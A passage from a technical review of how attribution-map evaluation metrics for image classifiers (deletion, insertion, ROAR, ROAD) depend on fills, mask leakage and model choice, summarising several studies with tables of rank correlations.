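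The shapes of the two curves explain the difference. Deletion starts from the intact image and the output soon falls, so most of the area under the curve comes from the first steps. Insertion starts from pure fill, and the output must rise while much of the image is still missing. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion scores are highest for whichever method gets the classifier out of this unfamiliar state in the fewest steps. The same methods may do this well under any fill, which would keep the ranking stable.

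The measurements show where the area comes from, but the link to the stable ranking is an inference. A metric that measured faithfulness correctly would also give the same ranking under every fill, so stability alone cannot show which explanation is right. Running the test backwards from the intact image would not help, because a full LeRF curve with the same fill contains exactly the same images.

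### The trade-off between removing information and staying realistic

For deletion, Picard and colleagues blame fills that leave information behind. They tested how well fills remove the evidence in the pixels they cover without making the image too unlike the training data. They measured removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores fell, and similarity to the training data by the distance to the nearest training image.

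No existing fill met both requirements. The fills that removed more information also pushed the image out of distribution faster. Many fills were not neutral, because the ResNet50 confidently predicted some class for an image that contained only fill.

A generative model can produce realistic fills based on the surrounding image, but this can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, the tester removes it, and the generative model paints in new snow. In another of their examples, a scattered mask and a more structured one led to almost the same reconstruction, so two very different maps would get similar deletion scores.

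They therefore want a fill that does not depend on the image but does depend on the classifier, since a picture that looks empty to a person may not be empty for a particular network. Let h(x) be the activations that feed the network's last layer. The proposed fill is the image that brings these activations as close to zero as possible:

x* = the image x that minimises ‖h(x)‖²

The search keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. This keeps the result somewhat like a natural image. If all the activations reached zero, the class scores would depend only on the last layer's constant terms.

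The resulting images differ greatly between classifiers. On the ResNet50, the new fill gave a better trade-off than the existing ones. But Picard and colleagues do not show that it ranks attribution methods more correctly, which would require knowing the right ranking. They also acknowledge that the search may miss the best image. And even if the whole image produces no activation, pasting a piece of it into a photograph still creates new edges, and the piece might not be neutral.

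### When the fill changes the scores but not the order

The three methods that Møller and colleagues compared kept their order under every fill, but the gaps between them changed. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, their own method led RISE on insertion minus deletion by 0.199 with a zero fill and by 0.063 with blur. A change of that size could reverse the order of two methods with closer scores.

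With some fills, faithfulness scores barely differ between good maps and bad ones. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a fill, which was either the lowest intensity in the scan or a "black" or "white" value far outside the range of the data. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill because it stops the transformer from using the removed patches.

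| Removal | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

These are deletion scores, so lower is better. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, were the two best methods throughout. When patches were blacked out, both methods barely beat a random order, probably because a few black patches are enough to disrupt the classifier wherever they are. With attention masking, the gap over random order was 0.176.

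Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how the tester removes patches. Their clearest evidence is this change in the gap to a random order. The top-ranked method also changed, but the 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlapped every time, and the test set had only 116 scans.

Deletion and insertion also ranked the methods differently under attention masking. Their rankings of the six methods that explain a particular class had a correlation of about 0.6. Grad-SAM, another method based on gradients and attention, came third on deletion and last on insertion. Small differences between the weaker methods account for part of this disagreement, but the scores can evidently diverge even without any fill.

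### Rank correlations from a 2026 comparison

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Learn to Rank*, which lets us calculate the agreement more precisely. They scored ten methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They averaged every score over three fills (black, grey and blur).

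Besides deletion and insertion, they report two scores that track how often the classifier's top prediction is still correct. "Positive" perturbation uses the MoRF order, so a low score is good, and "negative" perturbation uses the LeRF order, so a high score is good. They also report the average drop, for which a low score is good. The tester scales the map to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and records the percentage by which the output falls.

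The paper's own method, AHA, is a network trained to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. A refined version adds three optimisation steps for each image. MDA also optimises these metrics, but it runs a new search for each image. TIS and ViT-CX hide or remove patches and observe the output. Bidirectional attention, transition attention and LeGrad use the transformer's attention and gradients. The table gives each method's rank when the maps explain the predicted class.

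| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Positive | Negative | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, refined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AHA | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| TIS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MDA | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Bidirectional attention | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Transition attention | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| LeGrad | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| ViT-CX | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
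| Grad-CAM | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

AHA and MDA share a rank on insertion because both scored 0.6112. Deletion and insertion have a correlation of 0.97, so they are nearly interchangeable on this classifier. Average drop correlates less with either score, at 0.50 with deletion and 0.53 with insertion. It depends on the attribution values as well as their order, so MDA can come fourth on deletion and ninth on average drop.

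Schinagl and colleagues also tested the same ten methods on ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and seven methods on a ConvNeXt. The agreement was much weaker there.

| Pair of scores | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insertion and negative | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Deletion and insertion | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Deletion and negative | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

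The first two rows were bound to be high. Deletion and positive perturbation remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the output they record, while insertion adds pixels in the reverse of the order in which negative perturbation (LeRF) removes them. The last two rows compare the two removal orders, and the results depend heavily on the classifier. On ViT-B/32, TIS narrowly beats the refined AHA on insertion (0.609 against 0.608) but loses clearly on deletion (0.170 against 0.126, where lower is better).

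Each score is an average over the same three fills, so different fills cannot explain these conflicts. The remaining explanation is interactions between features. If a classifier were additive, the deletion and insertion scores would add up to the same total for every method. The totals range from 0.73 to 0.78 on ViT-B/16, from 0.71 to 0.79 on ViT-B/32 and from 0.77 to 0.92 on ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt, which has the widest range, also has the weakest agreement between deletion and insertion.

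On ConvNeXt, all four scores rank Grad-CAM and four related methods in the same order, and disagree only about where AHA ranks relative to them. The basic version of AHA beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin on deletion (0.174 against 0.275) but loses on insertion (0.591 against 0.627). AHA's maps are detailed and follow the outlines of objects, while those of the Grad-CAM family show coarse patches. This fits the earlier finding that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. A study can therefore find near-perfect agreement between scores simply because it compares similar methods.

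On ConvNeXt, the deletion ranking is the same with black, grey and blur fills, but the insertion ranking changes. The refined AHA comes first with blur but falls behind four of the five Grad-CAM methods with grey. On ViT-B/16, the choice of fill has almost no effect on either ranking. Deletion is evidently not always less stable than insertion, as it was in the results of Picard and colleagues, although three fills are a much milder test than their 11, and the methods also differ.

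The choice of images can matter as much as the fill. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/16 comparison under the MDA paper's protocol, which uses 5,000 images that the classifier recognises with high confidence, a black fill for deletion and a blur for insertion. For the nine methods in both comparisons, the correlation between deletion and insertion scores fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

MDA itself drops from fourth to seventh on deletion. It also came fourth with a black fill on the full set of images, so the cause must be the selection of images or some other detail of the protocol rather than the fill. Tomsett and colleagues similarly found that their LeRF results depended on how confident the classifier was.

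### How far one classifier can settle the question

Testing a single classifier is enough to prove that ranking conflicts occur on trained networks and to examine their causes closely, but not to show how common the conflicts are or which metric is generally more reliable. For example, deletion and insertion rank different methods first on ConvNeXt, but a researcher who tested only ViT-B/16 could conclude that the two metrics are interchangeable.

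The ranking also varies between classifiers under the same metric. In their own comparison, Møller and colleagues' method had the highest insertion minus deletion score on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Tomsett and colleagues said their results illustrate that metrics can be unreliable, and advised users to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

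## Class information leaking through the shape of the removed region

ROAR trains a new classifier on the altered images, and this classifier can learn from anything in them that predicts the class, including the position and shape of the removed regions. Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage and propose it as a cause of the conflict between the MoRF and LeRF rankings.

Their example is a two-class task in which an object is on either the left or the right of the image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the tester paints over the left side of some images and the right side of others. The object is gone, but a retrained classifier can still label every image correctly by checking which side is painted. Accuracy does not fall, so the method gets a bad ROAR score even though it marked the right pixels.

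### Separating the pixels from the mask

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to separate class information in the pixels from that in the shape of the removed region. I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. I(A; B | D) is the same quantity when D is already known.

Let C be the class, x′ the altered image and M the mask, which records which pixels the tester removed. The accuracy of the retrained classifier depends on how much information x′ contains about C, written I(C; x′). If there are two equally common classes and x′ contains I bits about C, the best possible accuracy is at least (1 + I)/2, and I also sets an upper limit. With half a bit, for example, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%. More information almost always means higher accuracy, so we can use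 I(C; x′) in place of the test result.

The mask and the altered image together contain a certain amount of information about the class, and the total is the same whichever of the two comes first:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

Rearranging this gives the identity at the centre of the paper:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

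Feature information is what the altered image reveals about the class once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add about the class once the altered image is known. If the hole is plainly visible, the altered image already contains the mask, so the mitigator is zero and nothing offsets the mask information.

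The table applies the identity to the left-or-right task. Rong and colleagues describe the case in the first two rows, and the third row is an additional case.

| What the tester removes | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object, leaving a visible hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| The object, with a fill that hides the hole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
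| The empty side, with a fill that hides the hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |

In the third row, a bad attribution method marks the side without the object. The object is still in the image, so the classifier can use it, whereas in the first row the classifier has to rely on the hole. The numbers are the same in both rows because feature information counts only what the pixels add to the mask, and here the mask already determines the class. A large mask term with no mitigator therefore does not prove that a classifier used the mask, because the pixels may contain the same information.

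### Opposite effects on the two removal orders

Leakage raises the retrained classifier's accuracy, which hurts an attribution method's score under MoRF and helps it under LeRF. If one method's masks reveal more about the class than another's, leakage can make the first method rank below the second under MoRF and above it under LeRF.

An even cruder distortion is possible with LeRF. Rong and colleagues imagine an attribution map that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, whatever the image shows. A retrained classifier could identify the class from the location of the removed pixels, so this useless map would get the best possible LeRF score.

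Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which came last under MoRF and first under LeRF, fits this account. On CIFAR-10, the original classifier had an accuracy of 84.5%. After the tester painted over the highest-ranked half of the pixels, a retrained classifier still reached 75.0%. With the top 90% painted over, it reached 65%. With the lower-ranked half removed instead, accuracy was 81.3%.

### A classifier that sees only masks

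To measure how much class information the masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, on masks alone. The masks showed which pixels would be removed but not their colours. They came from eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network), and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad² and VarGrad versions of each.

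Using masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, this classifier reached almost 80% accuracy on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%. It was only about five percentage points worse than the classifier that saw the full images.

When the removed pixels were filled with the dataset's mean colour, a small network with three convolutional layers could find the mask from the altered image, correctly identifying almost every pixel as original or filled. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero in this case.

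Together these results show that a retrained classifier could have inferred the class from the holes, but not how much it relied on them, since the remaining pixels may also reveal the class. Measuring this reliance requires a test in which the holes are harder to detect.

### A fill that is hard to detect

Rong and colleagues' noisy linear fill estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. This works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate for the removed pixel is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5.

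When some of a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel gives one equation, and the computer solves all the equations together. The tester then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings. The small network that had easily found the mean-coloured pixels made many more mistakes with this fill.

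With the new fill, the four methods based on Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order under MoRF and LeRF: SmoothGrad, plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad², VarGrad. SmoothGrad moved from last place to first under MoRF. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

The noisy linear fill also made retraining less important. It raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 under MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 under LeRF. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend using the fill without retraining, a procedure they call ROAD. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

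### Whether leakage explains the improvement

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause a large part of the inconsistency. But the new fill improved agreement almost as much with a fixed classifier, which cannot learn to infer the class from a mask, as it did with retraining, so something other than learned leakage must have contributed.

The accuracies in the paper's appendix point to the other cause. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad after the tester removed half of the pixels.

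| Test | Mean colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, MoRF | 75.0% | 67.5% |
| Retrained, LeRF | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Fixed classifier, MoRF | 14.7% | 45.6% |
| Fixed classifier, LeRF | 57.6% | 81.0% |

With retraining, using the new fill to hide the holes lowered MoRF accuracy by about seven points, as the leakage account predicts. For the fixed classifier, the new fill raised accuracy by 31 points under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. Leakage cannot explain this increase, because hiding a helpful clue should lower accuracy. The mean-coloured pixels had probably made the images so unfamiliar that the classifier stopped working properly, and the new fill reduced this distribution shift.

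The masks alone were enough for almost 80% accuracy, yet making the holes hard to see lowered accuracy on the images by only seven points, to 67.5%. Much of the class information in the masks must therefore also be in the remaining pixels, unless the new fill still reveals a good part of the mask or restores some of the removed evidence. Still, seven points can easily change a ranking. In the same test, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad scored 73.4% with the mean colour, 1.6 points below Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, but three points above it with the new fill.

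Rong and colleagues also tried a generative fill and repeated the experiments on Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs of 101 dishes. These are the correlations between the MoRF and LeRF rankings:

| Dataset and test | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill | Generative fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
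| Food-101, fixed classifier | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the generative fill hid the mask best but produced less agreement than the noisy linear fill, both with and without retraining. This suggests that leakage is not the only cause of the conflict. The generative fill may have done worse because it invents details, such as new patterns on a dog's fur, and produces artefacts when most of the image is missing.

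Both fills that hide the mask improved agreement in the retrained tests on both datasets. This is the best evidence for the leakage theory, because the theory applies to retrained tests. Without retraining, both fills made agreement worse on Food-101. This includes ROAD, which uses the noisy linear fill without retraining, and whose two removal orders gave unrelated rankings on that dataset.

Rong and colleagues point out that the Food-101 curves lie close together, so small differences can change the ranks. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the case for treating the higher agreement on CIFAR-10 as evidence that the new rankings are more accurate.

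The case for skipping retraining is stronger. On Food-101, the noisy linear fill raised the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining from 0.12 to 0.81 under MoRF and from 0.02 to 0.81 under LeRF. However, the experiments used only one classifier design per dataset, and only later benchmarks tested ROAD on a wider range of models.

### Mask shapes and classifiers without retraining

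A fixed classifier cannot learn from the masks in a test, but it may already respond to their shapes. A hole shaped like sunglasses looks much like sunglasses, especially if the fill is black. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested this on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Researchers took images that the network classified correctly and masked the object exactly along its outline. As a control, they cut the mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area and colour the same but destroyed the outline. The rearranged mask also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should be much higher than with the intact mask.

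For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking, the paper's own technique. Layer masking applies the mask inside every layer so that the network processes only the visible region. The smaller gap suggests that the classifier recognised some objects by their silhouettes. The mask's colour may have helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Training with grey patches made the network far more robust to missing regions, but it still relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

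Mask shapes can also mislead a fixed classifier. Scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out square patches in a random order, accuracy averaged 0.18 over the whole curve. When they removed the most salient patches first, it averaged 0.34, because those patches usually lie together and look less like a maze. A deletion test based on accuracy rewards lower averages, so it would have ranked the random order above the saliency map. With layer masking, the random order averaged 0.58 and the saliency map 0.48, which reverses the ranking.

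The shape of the removed region can therefore affect a ranking even without retraining. But it may raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the shape resembles, so it does not make MoRF and LeRF rankings diverge as predictably as learned leakage does.

### Negative attributions as a rival explanation

ROAR's odd results may also come from the pixels that stay in the image. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that MoRF removes features with negative attributions last, although these features can reveal a lot about the class.

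Suppose a patch of fur raises a classifier's raw score for "cat" by 0.5 and its score for "lynx" by 2. If the two classes were equally likely before, the fur lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to 18%, so it gets a negative attribution for "cat" even though it is evidence for a cat. After the tester removes the better evidence, a retrained classifier can use the fur to recognise cats. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, such secondary evidence becomes more informative about the class after the removal.

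In one test, they removed 90% of the features, ranked by Integrated Gradients, and retrained the classifier. When they ranked features by the absolute value of their attributions, so that strongly negative ones were also removed early, accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal. Accuracy was higher with the usual ROAR order, which makes Integrated Gradients look worse than it is.

Leakage through the mask and leakage through negative features can occur together, and both raise accuracy under MoRF. But negative features cannot easily explain why SmoothGrad moved from last to first when Rong and colleagues changed the fill. They removed the same pixels with both fills, so the same negative features stayed in the image.

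Cai and colleagues object to changing the fill at all. Most attribution methods measure importance relative to a reference input, so a test that replaces pixels with anything else may no longer match what the attribution means. They prefer to remove features in LeRF order, keeping the top-ranked ones, and then retrain. To save time, they fine-tune the original classifier instead of training a new one, and their fastest version updates only the final layer.

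Their remedy solves the problem of negative features, but LeRF (removing the least relevant features first) is the order in which leakage through the mask helps a method. If the fill is easy to see, a method whose masks reveal the class could still score higher than it should.

### Explainers that encode the prediction in their selection

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) described a similar problem in the explanation methods themselves, a year before Rong and colleagues' work. Methods such as L2X and INVASE train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor then predicts the class from those features alone. This should lead the selector to choose the most informative features, but with joint training it can also learn to encode the class in which features it chooses.

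In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel in each image, and its predictor identified 96% of the digits. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have relied on the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues show that the training objective itself allows this. They prove that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never needs more than one feature.

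To detect such codes, they introduced EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs with randomly hidden features. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this predictor has to learn from the feature values. The table shows the accuracy on the digits. REAL-X is the paper's own explainer, whose predictor also trains on random masks.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
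|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X ranks best when scored by its own predictor and worst when scored by EVAL-X. Part of this drop in rank is unavoidable, since no selection of one pixel could do well under EVAL-X. But the comparison shows how much a predictor can learn from the choice of pixels when it trains on the explainer's own masks. ROAR also retrains its classifier on such masks, and Jethani and colleagues warn that the classifier can learn the same codes.

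*Don't be fooled* (2023), a later paper on label leakage, distinguishes explainers that receive the class as an input from those, like REAL-X, that receive only the features. An explainer that receives the true class can pass it on even when the image does not show it clearly.

### Leakage that a mask-only classifier would miss

A mask can also leak information about the class even if the mask alone doesn't help predict it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if knowing which features were chosen helps predict the class even when the values of those features are already known.

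They built images with two animal pictures, one above the other, next to patches of colour. If the colour is blue, the label is the animal in the top picture. If it is red, the label is the animal in the bottom picture. One of their explanations selects the picture that determines the label but leaves out the colour.

The position of the selected picture reveals the colour but not whether the label is "dog" or "cat", so a classifier that saw only the masks would have to guess. But the position does help predict the label when the classifier also sees the picture. If dogs and cats are equally common and the two pictures are independent, a dog in the top picture means the label is "dog" 75% of the time. If the explanation selected that picture, the label is always "dog". In the identity from Rong and colleagues, this extra information would count as feature information, because that term assumes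 the mask is known.

Puli and colleagues scored this and four other explanations with ROAR, EVAL-X and their own metric, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant picture (optimal) | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom picture | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
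| Encodes the class in the position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encodes the class through the most predictive patch | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant picture without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave a low score to the explanation that encodes the class in the position, but it scored the other two encoding explanations as high as the optimal one. EVAL-X ranked the optimal explanation first but ranked two encoding explanations above a non-encoding one. STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding explanations above all the others. It was designed to do so, and it depends on additional trained models that can be wrong. The table also shows that ROAR ranks the explanation that leaves out the colour above the constant one, while STRIPE-X ranks the constant one higher.

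Real data also contain features that, like the colour, determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin can indicate whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. In the synthetic tests of Jethani and colleagues, L2X and INVASE selected such a feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, whereas REAL-X always selected it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends their analysis to a wider range of these "switch features" and to any number of classes, and finds that L2X and INVASE can still leak information.

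### Later checks on leakage in removal tests

One way to test the leakage account is to use explanations whose correct order is known. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) replaced growing shares of attribution maps with random noise, so maps with less noise should rank higher. They used Grad-CAM maps for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The LeRF order ranked the maps correctly both with and without retraining. Without retraining, the MoRF order was almost correct too, with a correlation of −0.97, where −1 is perfect on the paper's scale. With retraining, the correlation was 0.63, so the ranking was largely backwards. Leakage would produce this pattern, because noise scrambles the masks, so the cleanest maps reveal the most about the class and keep the retrained accuracy highest. High accuracy counts against a map under MoRF and for it under LeRF.

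The other results fit the leakage explanation less well. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the MoRF ranking was backwards even for the fixed classifier (0.81) and more so after retraining (0.99). With SmoothGrad² maps, retraining did not clearly worsen the ranking on either dataset. Leakage can therefore reverse a ranking, but unfamiliar inputs can apparently also reverse it without leakage.

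Zheng and colleagues' own metric fine-tunes the classifier once on randomly masked images, the same idea as in EVAL-X, and then removes only a limited random part of the marked region. On the Grad-CAM maps, its MoRF correlation was a perfect −1.00 on Tiny ImageNet and −0.60 on CIFAR-100. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by filling the marked region with the matching part of a clean image.

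ROAD is still used to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied it to three ImageNet classifiers. The paper's new method came first on all three under LeRF, but under MoRF it lost to a competitor on two, by 0.001 to 0.003. The paper says it filled the removed pixels using a "fixed imputer". If that means a constant colour, as "fixed" did for Rong and colleagues, the test lacks the part of ROAD that hides which pixels were removed.

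## Benchmarks over many models, datasets and scores

Researchers have applied the same metrics to many networks and datasets to find out how common ranking conflicts are. These benchmarks also show how much the ranking changes between networks under a single metric, which provides a baseline for judging how much it changes between metrics.

### Two removal orders on 13 networks

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods in a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They used 13 trained networks, covering six convolutional architectures and four datasets (satellite images, photographs of dishes, photographs of places, and ImageNet), though not every combination of the two. They tested each network in both removal orders, which made 26 test cases. In each case they recorded the network's accuracy as they removed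 pixels and ranked the methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

Nine of the networks combine three architectures with three datasets, so readers can see the effect of changing only the architecture or only the dataset. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changes | Pairs of rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Removal order (MoRF or LeRF) | 9 | 0 |
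| Network architecture | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |

On these networks, switching the removal order seems to disturb the ranking about as much as switching the architecture. None of the nine pairs of MoRF and LeRF rankings correlated strongly, but rankings from different architectures rarely did either. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation came last under MoRF on Inception-v4 but did much better on the other two ImageNet networks. If the true rate of strong correlations were one in nine for both kinds of switch, there would still be about a one in three chance of finding none among nine MoRF–LeRF pairs.

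The threshold of 0.8 is also high. Two random rankings of eight methods reach a correlation of 0.65 less than one time in 20, so many correlations that Duan and colleagues call moderate (0.6 to 0.8) are still well above chance.

Random noise in the scores is not the main cause of the changes. On a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training were almost identical, and the ranking after 50 was similar. But these all come from a single training run, and rankings might differ more between networks trained from different starting points.

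Two features of the test may have increased the disagreement between removal orders. Accuracy depends only on whether the top prediction is right, so even a classifier with additive class scores could produce different MoRF and LeRF rankings. The fill also greatly reduced accuracy. In the 12 cases plotted in the paper, the accuracy axes end at between about 20% and 60% of the original accuracy, even where the pixels ranked least relevant are removed first.

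### A retest of ROAD

Duan and colleagues then asked whether ROAD, which hides the removed pixels with a noisy linear fill, makes the rankings more consistent. They picked four cases at random: MoRF and LeRF on a ResNet-18 for satellite images, and MoRF and LeRF on an Inception-v4 for images of dishes. None of the six correlations between these cases was above 0.8, and they concluded that ROAD does no better than simple baselines on more varied models and datasets.

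Rong and colleagues proposed the fill to make the two removal orders agree on the same network, and only two of the six correlations test that. The other four compare different networks trained on different data, where they did not claim there would be agreement.

Those two results are also consistent with the original study, whose own correlations without retraining (0.58 and −0.03) would also fail a test that requires 0.8. The retest confirms that ROAD's ranking on one network poorly predicts its ranking on another, and that ROAD's fill does not reliably make the two orders agree closely.

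### Which metrics agree with each other

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) makes a wider comparison of metrics with a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. The inputs are images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds (sets of points that outline a 3D object), with three datasets and three architectures for each kind. Every combination of method, metric, network and dataset has scores for 50 examples.

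For each attribution method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks under the 11 faithfulness metrics varied less than random ranks would. On images, they varied less in 44% of cases on average. This was always true for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, and never true for occlusion.

The paper explains the result for occlusion by the method's resemblance to one of the metrics. Region perturbation, introduced by Samek and colleagues, overwrites whole patches of the image, much as occlusion does when it computes its attributions, and ranks occlusion third of 17. Deletion and pixel flipping remove much smaller groups of pixels and rank it 15th and 16th.

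Klein and colleagues publish the rank of every method under every metric, averaged over the image datasets and architectures. The Spearman correlations calculated from these ranks for the 55 pairs of metrics have a median of 0.26. Ten pairs have negative correlations, and four have correlations above 0.7. Insertion and deletion have the highest correlation, at 0.81, and their correlations with pixel flipping are 0.78 and 0.75, respectively.

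Pixel flipping and deletion are nearly the same test. Both remove pixels in order from most to least relevant, but the two implementations remove different numbers of pixels at a time, and Integrated Gradients ranks tenth on one and first on the other. The correlation between the two tests is 0.75, lower than the 0.81 between insertion and deletion, so on these images insertion and deletion agree about as well as any two metrics could be expected to.

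The lowest correlation, −0.74, is between ROAD and sufficiency. Sufficiency here measures how often inputs with similar attribution maps get the same prediction, unlike the metric of the same name that keeps only the top-ranked features. Klein and colleagues warn that 50 images are far too few to measure how often this happens on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Among the other ten metrics, the lowest correlation is −0.49, between ROAD and faithfulness correlation.

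ROAD also disagrees with deletion (−0.18), although both remove the most relevant pixels first. Klein and colleagues attribute this to ROAD's fill, which is meant to keep images closer to the training data. Another likely reason is that the fill estimates missing pixels from their neighbours. When a map marks isolated pixels, their neighbours remain and the fill restores most of what was removed, but the interior of a solid marked region is much harder to reconstruct.

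The ranks fit this explanation. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both produce fine-grained maps, rank first and second under Deletion but 12th and 14th under ROAD. (DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.) ROAD's top five methods, two based on a transformer's attention and three from the Grad-CAM family, all mark broad regions.

Agreement also depends on the kind of data:

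| Pair of metrics | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping and deletion | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| ROAD and deletion | −0.18 | 0.36 | −0.38 |

Part of the change comes from the fill, because on 3D data LATEC uses random noise instead of blur for insertion and instead of the linear fill for ROAD.

On volumes, three other metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation) rank all 17 methods identically. The shared order largely follows the order in which the paper lists the methods, so the identical rankings probably come from tied scores that the software ordered by position, rather than from real agreement between the metrics.

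### Redundant metrics and useless maps

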